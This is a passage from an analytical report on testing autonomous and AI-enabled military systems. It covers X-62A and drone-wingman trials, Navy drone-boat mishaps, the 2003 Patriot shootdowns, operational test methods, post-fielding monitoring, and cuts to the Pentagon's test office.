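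The school has since closed part of this gap. In the 2026 HAVE HEAT trials, agents used live infrared sensor data to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, and made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School*. Intercepts on the same flight aren't independent trials, so these 27 are weaker evidence than intercepts on 27 separate flights would be.

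Updates were still quick in another set of trials, Have Remy, in which agents learned to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin, which took part, said its engineers tested updates "in hours" and sent them to the aircraft in the field, according to The Aviationist (2026). Quick updates let engineers correct a fault the day after a pilot finds it, but they make it hard to build up a long record for any one version. Engineers have also used the aircraft to test safeguards. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a safety limiter passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including deliberate attempts by a human pilot to break the limits.

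### Fighters with nobody aboard

The Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from their pilots. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A, and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. The programme divides the software into two parts. Flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, keeps the aircraft flying. Mission autonomy, which Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing, chooses manoeuvres to carry out a person's instructions. It is unclear how much of the mission autonomy was developed using machine learning.

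The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and made its first semi-autonomous flight with Collins's software in early 2026 (FLYING Magazine, *Autonomous Air Force Fighter Drones Are Being Put to the Test*). The YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously from its first flight test in October 2025 (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). Testing the airframe first, as with the YFQ-42A, is closer to a classic build-up because a problem on an early flight has fewer possible causes. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because "semi-autonomous" can mean anything from following a stored route to choosing tactics.

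On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert. No one was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A review by General Atomics and the Air Force found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). An autopilot needs both figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If its estimate of the centre of gravity is too far forward, for example, it may raise the nose too sharply.

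The company's president told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for this prototype. The more than nine million flight hours logged by General Atomics' drones were weak evidence about a new autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* points out that the autopilot is separate from the mission autonomy, the software that makes the aircraft's decisions. The crash therefore shouldn't count as a failure of the "AI pilot", and even a perfect test record for the mission software would not have prevented it.

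The aircraft was flying again by 21 May with corrected software. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the episode supported its policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. This policy is reasonable when nobody is aboard and the ground below is empty, because testers can attempt things that would be reckless in the X-62A. But it reduces operational risk only for the faults that trials trigger, and a weight error that causes a crash just after takeoff is easier to trigger than a mistake about which aircraft is hostile.

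Later trials added weapons and crewed aircraft. In July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, which exists only in the test data, and the U.S. Air Force stressed that people kept oversight of weapon release. In October the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). By 1 December a YFQ-42A flying over the Mojave Desert had also fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, from its internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Four of the aircraft were also taking part in the programme's largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

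### Drone boats off California

The Navy's trials of small autonomous boats in 2025 went less smoothly and were closer to the patrol boat's situation. Many used the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, a 16-foot boat built by BlackSea Technologies that can run other companies' autonomy software. The Pentagon was trying to field thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Three mishaps in three months became public, each with a different mix of causes.

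In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled. Crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal also saw a report in which four sailors warned of "potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The fault seems to lie in the autonomy software or its configuration. Idling was presumably meant as a safe response to a problem, but a boat that stops among other vessels becomes an obstacle to them.

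On 23 June an unmanned boat under tow in Channel Islands Harbor started its engine, then overtook and capsized the support boat. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. The Navy's preliminary explanation was an "inadvertent command", but it wouldn't say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (DefenseScoop, *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

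Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly released the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. Its software, from the defence company L3Harris, had a rule to stay 80 metres from all other objects, but the boat was tied to a support boat by a tow line. The towed boat sped away, swerved from side to side on the line and overturned the support boat.

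The first cause was therefore human error, made easier by a design that let one mistaken message release the lock. The autonomy then followed a rule that made sense at sea but was dangerous on a tow line, which is the kind of unsafe control action STPA looks for. After the capsizing, the boat turned back and advanced quickly towards the support boat, for reasons that remain unclear. The distance rule should have prevented this. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee and defended its software. The boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a more prominent display of their operating mode.

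In July, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another struck its starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. Reuters reported the collision in August with video that two of its sources verified. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

The public evidence doesn't establish that the collision was a failure of collision avoidance. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both the capsizing and the collision involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The moving boat may have failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but computed the wrong maneuver, or computed the right maneuver but sent a command that never reached the rudder. Its collision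 avoidance may also not have been switched on. Investigators would need a time-stamped record of the operating mode, the vessels the boat was tracking, the commands its software issued and the commands its engine and rudder received to determine which of these happened.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused an L3Harris contract worth close to $20 million, according to Reuters. The Navy kept using the BlackSea boats and in July 2026 confirmed their first live-fire training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*).

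### What range safety rules leave untested

These trials exposed faults that the teams' simulations either had not contained or had not revealed in time. Live trials can include a tow line, a mistaken message from the dock or a wrong centre of gravity even if nobody thought of them beforehand. They also involve tired people who press the wrong button, and equipment from companies that may never have tested their software together.

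But range safety rules, which protect participants and anyone nearby, keep testers away from many of the conditions that matter most. The boats off California were supposed to leave their autonomy switched off until they were well out to sea. The rule was sensible, as the capsizing showed, but it kept the software out of the crowded water near the harbour, where a boat built to patrol harbour approaches would need its hardest trials.

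Combat conditions are even harder to reproduce. The pilot opposing the X-62A was a trained colleague who followed safety rules and wanted both aircraft to land safely. Because the X-62A had pilots aboard, testers could not fire a real missile at it to see whether the agent would evade it. Firing a missile at a digital target can show that the weapon leaves the aircraft cleanly, but not whether the software would mistake an airliner for a bomber. Jamming can also affect ships and aircraft outside the trial, so testers have to limit where and when they use it.

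Testers can recover some but not all of this by using remote ranges, expendable target boats and simulated traffic fed to real sensors. No harbour master would let the patrol boat head for a ferry with 300 passengers to test whether it turns away at the last moment. The navy will have to test that encounter in a simulator that live trials have checked only at safer distances.

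## Operational trials and the record in service

In an operational trial, the people who will use the system operate it, still under the range's safety rules. Testers give a unit a whole mission to carry out against opponents who are trying to win, with the equipment, training and spare parts it would have in service.

### Designing the trial

To test the patrol boat, the navy might send four boats from the production line to a harbour squadron for thirty nights. Sailors who have passed the ordinary training course run the station ashore, and others repair the boats with the manuals and spares the fleet will get. The developers don't change the software until the trial ends. A separate unit plays the intruders. It can arrive at any hour, disguise a fast boat as a trawler and change its tactics when it learns what works. Chartered fishing boats and yachts act as innocent traffic.

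The testers judge the squadron's whole mission, which is to report intruders before they reach the harbour. Suppose a boat is ready to sail 80 per cent of the time, detects 95 per cent of the intruders near it and classifies 90 per cent of those correctly, and the operator passes on 85 per cent of the correct alarms in time. If these chances are independent, the squadron reports 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 58 per cent, of the intruders, even though each of the four figures might have seemed acceptable in its own test. Whether 58 per cent is a reason to reject the boat depends partly on how well crewed boats do on similar nights, so the testers should run trials with crewed boats too.

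Ordinary crews still have to know the equipment. Hawley (2007), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that if a badly trained crew does badly, testers can't tell whether to blame the crew or the machine. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the soldiers who use it. Planners sometimes respond to poor training by scripting the events so that the crew can cope. Congressional auditors call the result a "hollow test", meaning that the trial takes place but nobody learns much from it.

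The patrol boat's testers could avoid this by giving the sailors exactly the training course the fleet will get, and checking before the first night that they have reached the course's standard. If they haven't, the course is inadequate, and the navy should fix it before spending thirty nights at sea.

### Measuring the operator and the machine together

The Department of Defense manual on testing AI-enabled systems lists human factors for operational testers to evaluate, including how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. It gives no method for measuring either.

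Testers can measure how well operators predict the boat's behaviour by blanking their screens at random moments and asking what the boat will do in the next 30 seconds. Suppose operators answer correctly in 108 of 120 ordinary encounters (90 per cent), but in only 12 of 30 encounters outside the conditions the boat was designed for (40 per cent). Their predictions are then much less reliable when the boat needs a lot of supervision than when it needs little. The manual tells testers to cover both situations, and a single average of 80 per cent would hide the difference.

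The boat should start turning at least 90 seconds before its closest approach to another vessel. Suppose a turn that starts later than 40 seconds before that point cannot prevent a collision, and the radio link and rudder together take five seconds to respond. An operator who sees that the boat hasn't turned then has 45 seconds to notice, decide and send a command. If 20 operators face this fault and 16 of them act within 45 seconds, operator intervention works 80 per cent of the time. The average response time could still be 32 seconds, well within the limit, even though four operators acted too late.

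Testers can stage such faults on the real console with simulated traffic, but keeping them rare is harder. An operator who sees a fault every half hour will be watching for the next one, while an operator in service may go a month without seeing any. At one fault per eight-hour watch, a trial needs 160 hours of watchkeeping to produce 20 faults, and even that rate is probably far too high to be realistic.

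Testers also need to count how often an operator overrides the boat's correct decisions. Suppose the boat chooses a dangerous action in 10 of 100 encounters. The operator corrects eight of them, but also overrides nine of the 90 safe actions. If each needless override makes the encounter dangerous, the boat has 11 dangerous encounters with supervision and 10 without it.

Test measures should change with the operator's role. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to concentrate on the display when a person approves each action, and on alerts and the response to them when a person only supervises. When nobody can intervene, testers should check whether the system stays within its commander's intent. The guidebook also recommends allowing for stress, workload and fatigue. It says that the department's measures of human-autonomy teams "are not yet comprehensive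 or mature", and that people may react differently under stress than in a test.

### Published results from naval trials

The US Navy's Unmanned Influence Sweep System is an uncrewed boat that clears mines with sound and electromagnetic fields. It operates from the Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship. In 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the system was available only 29 per cent of the time, well below the Navy's minimum and too low for sustained minesweeping, according to Military Times' *The US has counter mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026). If a harbour relied on four patrol boats with the same availability, and they broke down independently, it would have no working boat about one night in four.

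Good steering software would not improve that figure. A ship's crew can keep a failing engine running, but an uncrewed boat has to be reliable enough to operate without that help. Only a trial with ordinary maintenance is likely to show whether it is that reliable.

Inside Defense reported that the Navy failed to collect "substantial" amounts of performance data during the trial because of problems with the minesweeper and with the ship's equipment for launching and recovering it. That detail came from a restricted version of the test office's annual report, so readers of the public version would not have known how much data was missing.

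A Navy official said the service had dealt with reliability faults in the vehicle's design, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*. It is unclear whether the repairs came before or after the 2022 finding. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* assessment for fiscal year 2025 still rates the minesweeper "not operationally suitable" on the basis of the 2022 report. The Navy did not operationally test the ship's mine-clearing equipment that year, so the repairs may have worked without a new trial to confirm it.

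A trial of Knifefish, an undersea drone that hunts for mines, had a different weakness. The Navy tested it in areas much like those where its developers had trained and tuned the program that classifies its sonar contacts. DOT&E's *Surface Mine Countermeasures (SMCM) Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV)*, which covers the 2019 fiscal year, says that the testing met its objectives but that the office could not assess how well the drone would perform in waters new to it. The same problem arises when an image classifier is tested on photographs from the harbour where its training photographs were taken. New photographs cost little compared with a second trial on a different seabed, which has to be planned and budgeted for from the start.

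The test office judged the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, neither operationally effective nor suitable, and found it vulnerable to cyberattack, although it flew longer than the previous model (Defense Daily's *DOT&E Reports MQ-8C Fire Scout Not Operationally Effective*). The Navy set up a team to work on the deficiencies.

None of these trials is recent, and apart from the remark about Knifefish's classifier, their public findings include little about how well the machines made decisions. The most detailed public account of machine decision-making comes from the wartime use of a much older system.

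### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can attack aircraft and missiles. A computer tracks and classifies objects on radar, and a crew sits at consoles in a van. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

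On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A symbol on the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The descending Tornado had met the computer's criteria for such a missile, which were based on flight path and other characteristics. Engineers had made the criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

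A working transponder, which answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly, would have prevented the classification. The Tornado's transponder had passed its ground check, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The board concluded that it had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the cockpit didn't display the fault. The missile battery could also have used a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it.

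The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that the system ran without human control. The crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. Planners had also set aircraft return routes without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

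*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew followed their rules and that the American investigation found no negligence. They had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The board estimated that they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. They might have called the neighbouring battery if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little except accept or reject what the screen showed.

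The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of one of two US Navy F/A-18s flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. According to a Washington Post account of the American investigation, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence centre above it in the chain of command. The centre might have caught the error, but it also designated the jet's path as a missile track.

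### How a small error rate killed three people

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired at a Patriot battery. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. But the war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, and about 41,000 coalition flights.

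According to Hawley, American batteries made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Their precision, as testers use the term for classifiers, was 82 per cent. But the two mistaken engagements came in 41,000 flights, or about one for every 20,500. To show by the zero-failure formula that the rate was below that level, the Army would have needed some 61,000 flights without a mistaken engagement, more than any test range could supply. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a battery, but others would have passed several, and the board estimated that there were millions of occasions when a battery might have observed a friendly aircraft.

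A trial with ten missiles and ten friendly aircraft would therefore almost certainly have gone well. After the war, the test office, DOT&E, stated in its fiscal year 2005 report that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators loaded with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

### What the earlier tests had missed

According to Hawley, a series of Army operational tests had already shown that Patriot's automatic logic could misclassify what it tracked, so rarity isn't the whole explanation. Software upgrades didn't fully correct the fault, and crew training never covered it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes and never tested that assumption.

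Part of the reason was the way testers evaluated the crew's role. In the early 1980s, crews operated Patriot largely by hand. As engineers automated more of it, the operators became supervisors, but evaluators kept studying the layout of the controls and handing out questionnaires. When a trial revealed a problem with human performance, officials often blamed training and promised to fix it later, but Hawley found that they mostly never did. Army drills, meanwhile, rewarded crews for carrying out set routines quickly.

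The identification equipment had a similar history. The Defense Science Board noted that the equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The Board recommended that crews train on confusing scenarios with surprises.

People wrote the criteria in Patriot's classification logic, none of which was learned from data, and the British board could read them and explain what was wrong with them. A trained classifier might have told a Tornado from a missile more often, but the 41,000 flights, the broken transponder and the crew's trust in the system would have been the same. There would also have been no list of criteria to tighten after a mistake. The Defense Science Board found that, even with written rules, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

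Hawley's team investigated the shootdowns and recommended changes, so he was not a detached observer, though he includes his own profession among those who failed to give warning. The Defense Science Board agreed with the main recommendation, to give operators more control. The full versions of the board's report and the Army's inquiry were classified, so outsiders can't check which scenarios the earlier tests contained.

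### Giving control back to the crew

After the shootdowns, some units put their launchers on standby to stop the system from firing automatically. Engineers later added a Weapon Safe mode, in which operators have to consent to each engagement, according to Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also planned a new battalion-level coordination centre to give decision-makers a wider view.

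The Tornado's crew might have died even under these rules. According to the British account, soldiers chose to launch the missile, believing the symbol on their screen was correct. Requiring an operator's consent helps only if the operator has some reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the display.

A software update meant to correct the problems of 2003 went into an operational test a few years later. The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, and Hawley's team watched it complete its scheduled training events without reaching the required performance. In the test, mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley's team still came under heavy pressure to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise of later fixes.

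Hawley also found a gap in how the Army acts on test results. A programme manager has to produce a plan for correcting equipment faults, and the Army's independent evaluator tracks its progress. Nobody had the same duty when a test showed that training was inadequate, because the evaluator had no authority over the commands that run it. A system whose safety depends on an alert supervisor could therefore have its equipment faults corrected while the supervisor's training remained inadequate.

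More human control hasn't ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy Super Hornets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship cruise missiles. It shot one down, and the crew ejected. A missile narrowly missed the other (Task & Purpose). The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, according to the investigation quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). A test that assumed this officer would intervene within 45 seconds would have greatly underestimated the delay.

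### Testing after fielding

An operational trial covers one version of a system in one set of conditions, and both will change. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when to test the system again after fielding. It also tells testers to enable "timely detection of data drift", which occurs when what the system encounters starts to differ from the data its developers used.

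The simplest check is to compare the system's current reports with its past ones. Suppose the boat's classifier has always labelled about 10 per cent of vessels as trawlers, but this month it labels 90 of 500, or 18 per cent. If these were 500 separate vessels, chance would almost never produce such a jump, so something has changed. The cause might be a change in the harbour, such as the fishing season, or a fault in the boat, such as salt on the lens that makes yachts look like trawlers. Someone has to look at the pictures to find out which.

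Detecting a loss of accuracy requires vessels whose identity has been confirmed, and these are scarce at sea. Suppose the classifier used to miss 5 per cent of trawlers and now misses 10 per cent. If sailors check 40 trawlers a month, they should expect to find four misses instead of two, but an unchanged classifier would also miss four or more in about one month in seven. With 400 trawlers, they should expect 40 misses instead of 20, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. A single harbour may need most of a year to check that many, so the navy would do better to pool the results from all its harbours, while still watching for problems confined to one.

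Testers repeat earlier tests on each new version to see whether anything has stopped working. Suppose the old steering policy fails in 50 of 10,000 simulated encounters and the new one fails in 40. If the new policy has fixed 25 of the old failures, it must have introduced 15 new ones. Testers should examine those 15 one by one, because they may be harmless near misses or may have something in common, such as all involving ferries. The manual also calls for testers to keep adding encounters to the test set they hold back from the developers. Otherwise the developers will gradually fit each version to the old encounters, even without seeing them.

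Retesting can take much longer than retraining. According to DOT&E, the operational test of a later Patriot software update began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013, when its second regression test was completed. By contrast, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. Automation, which the manual encourages, can run 10,000 simulated encounters overnight, but it can't give sailors a month of night watches with the new version. If an update changes how the boat behaves, the predictions sailors learned to make about the old version may no longer hold.

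The manual calls for a fielded system to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if a new version misbehaves. Learned software has an advantage over a human crew here, because a navy can restore last month's weights exactly. But the old weights may not work if engineers have since replaced the radar, and the navy presumably had a reason to retire them. If the reason was a paint pattern that fooled the classifier, the same pattern could fool it again once the old weights are restored. Testers should rehearse the return at sea, including what the boat does while it loads the old software. Installing each update on one boat first would limit the damage from a fault that the tests missed.

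### Combat as a test

War supplies conditions that a trial can't, above all an enemy who is trying to kill the crew. But combat is often poorly recorded, so a weapon with a good combat record may still need other tests.

Patriot is again the best-documented example. In the 1991 Gulf War, its crews fired at Scud ballistic missiles. Eight years later, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed the dispute over how well Patriot had worked, in which two official Army studies conflicted with an analysis by two scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Although nobody could verify this combat record, it made the system more dangerous. According to Hawley, Patriot's seeming success encouraged a culture of engaging early and trusting the system without question, which is how its crews approached the 2003 war.

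The 2003 record is better but small. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. Even if all nine were successes, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 28 per cent on the failure rate. The missiles were also slower than the Scuds of 1991 and, unlike them, didn't break up in flight.

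For many weapons, outsiders don't know the number of attempts. Suppose a unit publishes 40 videos of autonomous drones hitting their targets. If it launched 50 drones, the hit rate is 80 per cent, and if it launched 500, it is 8 per cent. A drone that vanishes leaves little evidence of whether it was jammed, ran out of battery or misclassified a bush as a target. The unit has few reasons to publicise its failures and some good military reasons to hide them from the enemy.

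AI targeting aids raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. These programs suggest targets for people to approve, so they are not autonomous weapons. In the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry report, without giving an error rate, that it generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

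The figures show that the software can work at that pace in a real war, which might have been hard to show in a trial. To judge whether the targets were correct, an assessor would also need to know how many suggestions analysts rejected, how many of the accepted ones were wrong, and how many real targets the software missed. The totals would be the same whether 1 per cent of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong thing (130 strikes) or 5 per cent did (650).

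The pace is also not evidence of how carefully people checked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single analyst could hardly have done more than glance at each, while 20 working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will make people defer to the model. They cite no measurements from the campaign, but the Patriot crews deferred to a symbol on a radar screen, which is much less persuasive.

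Combat is much better at exposing faults than at measuring how often they occur. The loss of one Tornado proved that Patriot could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. The British board could explain the accident because it had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both British and American witnesses. A force that wants to learn as much from its drones would have to record the software version and sensor data for every launch, including the failures, and someone outside the unit should tally the results.

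In the 2016 fiscal year, the US Navy fielded two helicopter-borne systems, one to detect mines by laser and one to destroy them, without a full operational test. It has since given DOT&E data from their use in the fleet instead. In its assessment for 2025, DOT&E found those data insufficient to judge whether the systems work, and reported that the Navy's programme office does not intend to carry out the missing evaluation. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified the ships that carry the systems, with other mine-clearing forces, as replacements for the older minesweepers in the Middle East.

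## Audits of the test organisations

Auditors check whether testers have the staff, data and rules they need, and whether they follow those rules. For the patrol boat, an auditor could count the officials who review its test plan, check that the plan includes a model card, and ask whether the testers ever received the developer's data. These checks would not establish whether the boat turns away from ferries, since even a well-staffed office may miss a fault. But they can show how closely independent reviewers were able to examine the evidence, which helps an official decide how far to rely on a test report.

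### Staff cuts at the operational test office

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its civilian staff and drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. On 30 June 2026 GAO published its audit of the order's effects. The table shows how many civilian posts the office was authorised to have.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
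|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

News reports on the same audit give a higher starting figure than the table. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the office had 126 civilian posts before the cut, 106 of them filled. The table has no row for the policy and emerging technologies directorate that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished, which may explain some of the difference. The cut to 30 posts was 66 per cent by the table's figure and 76 per cent by the higher one.

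The loss of that directorate may affect the testing of learned systems. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI left out reinforcement learning, and it is unclear who in the smaller office would write the missing procedures for it.

The officials who assess individual programmes, known as action officers, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both. They reported a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, according to Military Times. An expert in that field would judge whether a trial of the patrol boat had included realistic jamming of its radio link.

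Hegseth's order also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, had managed the office's test data, and the stoppage disrupted access to those data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The remaining staff are also less senior. Before the cut, the office's deputy directors were senior executives, roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. Action officers now do those jobs on top of their own. A lower grade may make it harder for an official to tell an admiral that a test plan is inadequate. The current Director told GAO that he was trying to create more senior supervisory posts.

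Part of GAO's evidence comes from interviews with action officers, who stand to gain if the office grows. But the staffing figures come from the office's records, and the loss of data is a specific event that others could check.

### Why the oversight list is shorter

The office's list of programmes under oversight held between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found several reasons for the drop besides the staff cuts, which may also have contributed. Some programmes had finished testing, the services had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

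The drop of 92 programmes overstates the loss of scrutiny because it includes cancelled programmes, which need no oversight. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others, but it may have done so because they carried little risk or because it had no staff left to oversee them. Published accounts of the audit don't say how many programmes left the list for each reason.

The shorter list offset part of the staff cut. Before the cut, the four warfare areas had 62 posts for about 265 programmes, or about four per post. By January 2026 they had 28 posts for 173 programmes, or about six per post. With the old list, those 28 posts would have had more than nine programmes each. These averages ignore vacancies and count an aircraft carrier and a small drone as equal work.

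Fast-moving programmes get less of this oversight. The middle tier of acquisition is a route for developing prototypes and fielding new equipment quickly, without many of the traditional steps. In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on that route. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO reported that action officers worried the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but it did not report that the services had done so.

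The service's own test agency may still run an operational trial of a programme that is off the list. An autonomous weapon must also meet the testing requirements of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, however the department buys it. But without the Pentagon's test office, there may be nobody outside the service to reject a weak plan or report an unwelcome result. GAO made no formal recommendations in this audit, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier and classified programmes, whether the Director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data.

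### The Pentagon's reasons and the critics' answer

Hegseth justified the cuts in his memo by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He also expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

The redundancy argument has some basis, because the services' test agencies already plan and conduct the trials. But some of the overlap is deliberate. Congress created the office in 1983 to check the services' work, largely because people running a programme have reasons to hide bad results. Removing a duplicate form saves time without reducing safety, but safety may suffer if a second reviewer is removed.

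On speed, Hegseth has said that the department means "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Waiting years for equipment also endangers troops, and an earlier GAO audit found that major programmes now expect to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. It is less clear that testing causes the delays, because the same audit found that many programmes begin with unrealistic plans and that tests reveal the problem late. Commenting on a draft, the department and the Navy objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. If they are right, cutting test oversight will do little to speed up delivery.

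The estimate that the department would save $300 million is difficult to assess. GAO's 2026 audit examined staffing and oversight, not the savings. Congress had given the test office 60 days from the passage of the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganisation affected its work, but Military Times reports that the office had not done so by May 2026.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that a skeleton staff could not oversee critical programmes adequately. GAO's findings support his warning about capacity, but they don't include a confirmed case in which troops received a weapon with a fault that the larger office would have caught. This is only weak reassurance, because a smaller office will also document fewer faults.

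### The missing public reports

By August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, wrote to Hegseth that month to ask why. They called transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons one of the office's most important functions and asked the department to restore the reports.

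Taking old reports off a website makes the record harder for people outside Congress to use, although copies survive elsewhere. Engineers on other programmes, for example, will find it harder to learn from the trials of the Navy's uncrewed minesweeper and the Knifefish undersea drone. The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report, and the removal doesn't prove that the office has stopped doing so.

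One argument for withholding some findings is that an enemy could exploit a published weakness. The office could already address this by putting sensitive details in a restricted version, as it did for the minesweeper. Removing the public version leaves outsiders to rely on the services' and manufacturers' own accounts of how their systems perform.

### Testing that starts too late

The earlier audit, published in December 2025, looked at how the department tests weapons. GAO compared its policies with four practices of leading companies:

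- involving testers in early decisions about how to develop and buy a product
- testing repeatedly during development, with each round informing the next design
- giving testers a digital twin (a virtual copy of the product that engineers keep up to date) and the linked design data behind it
- collecting feedback from users throughout

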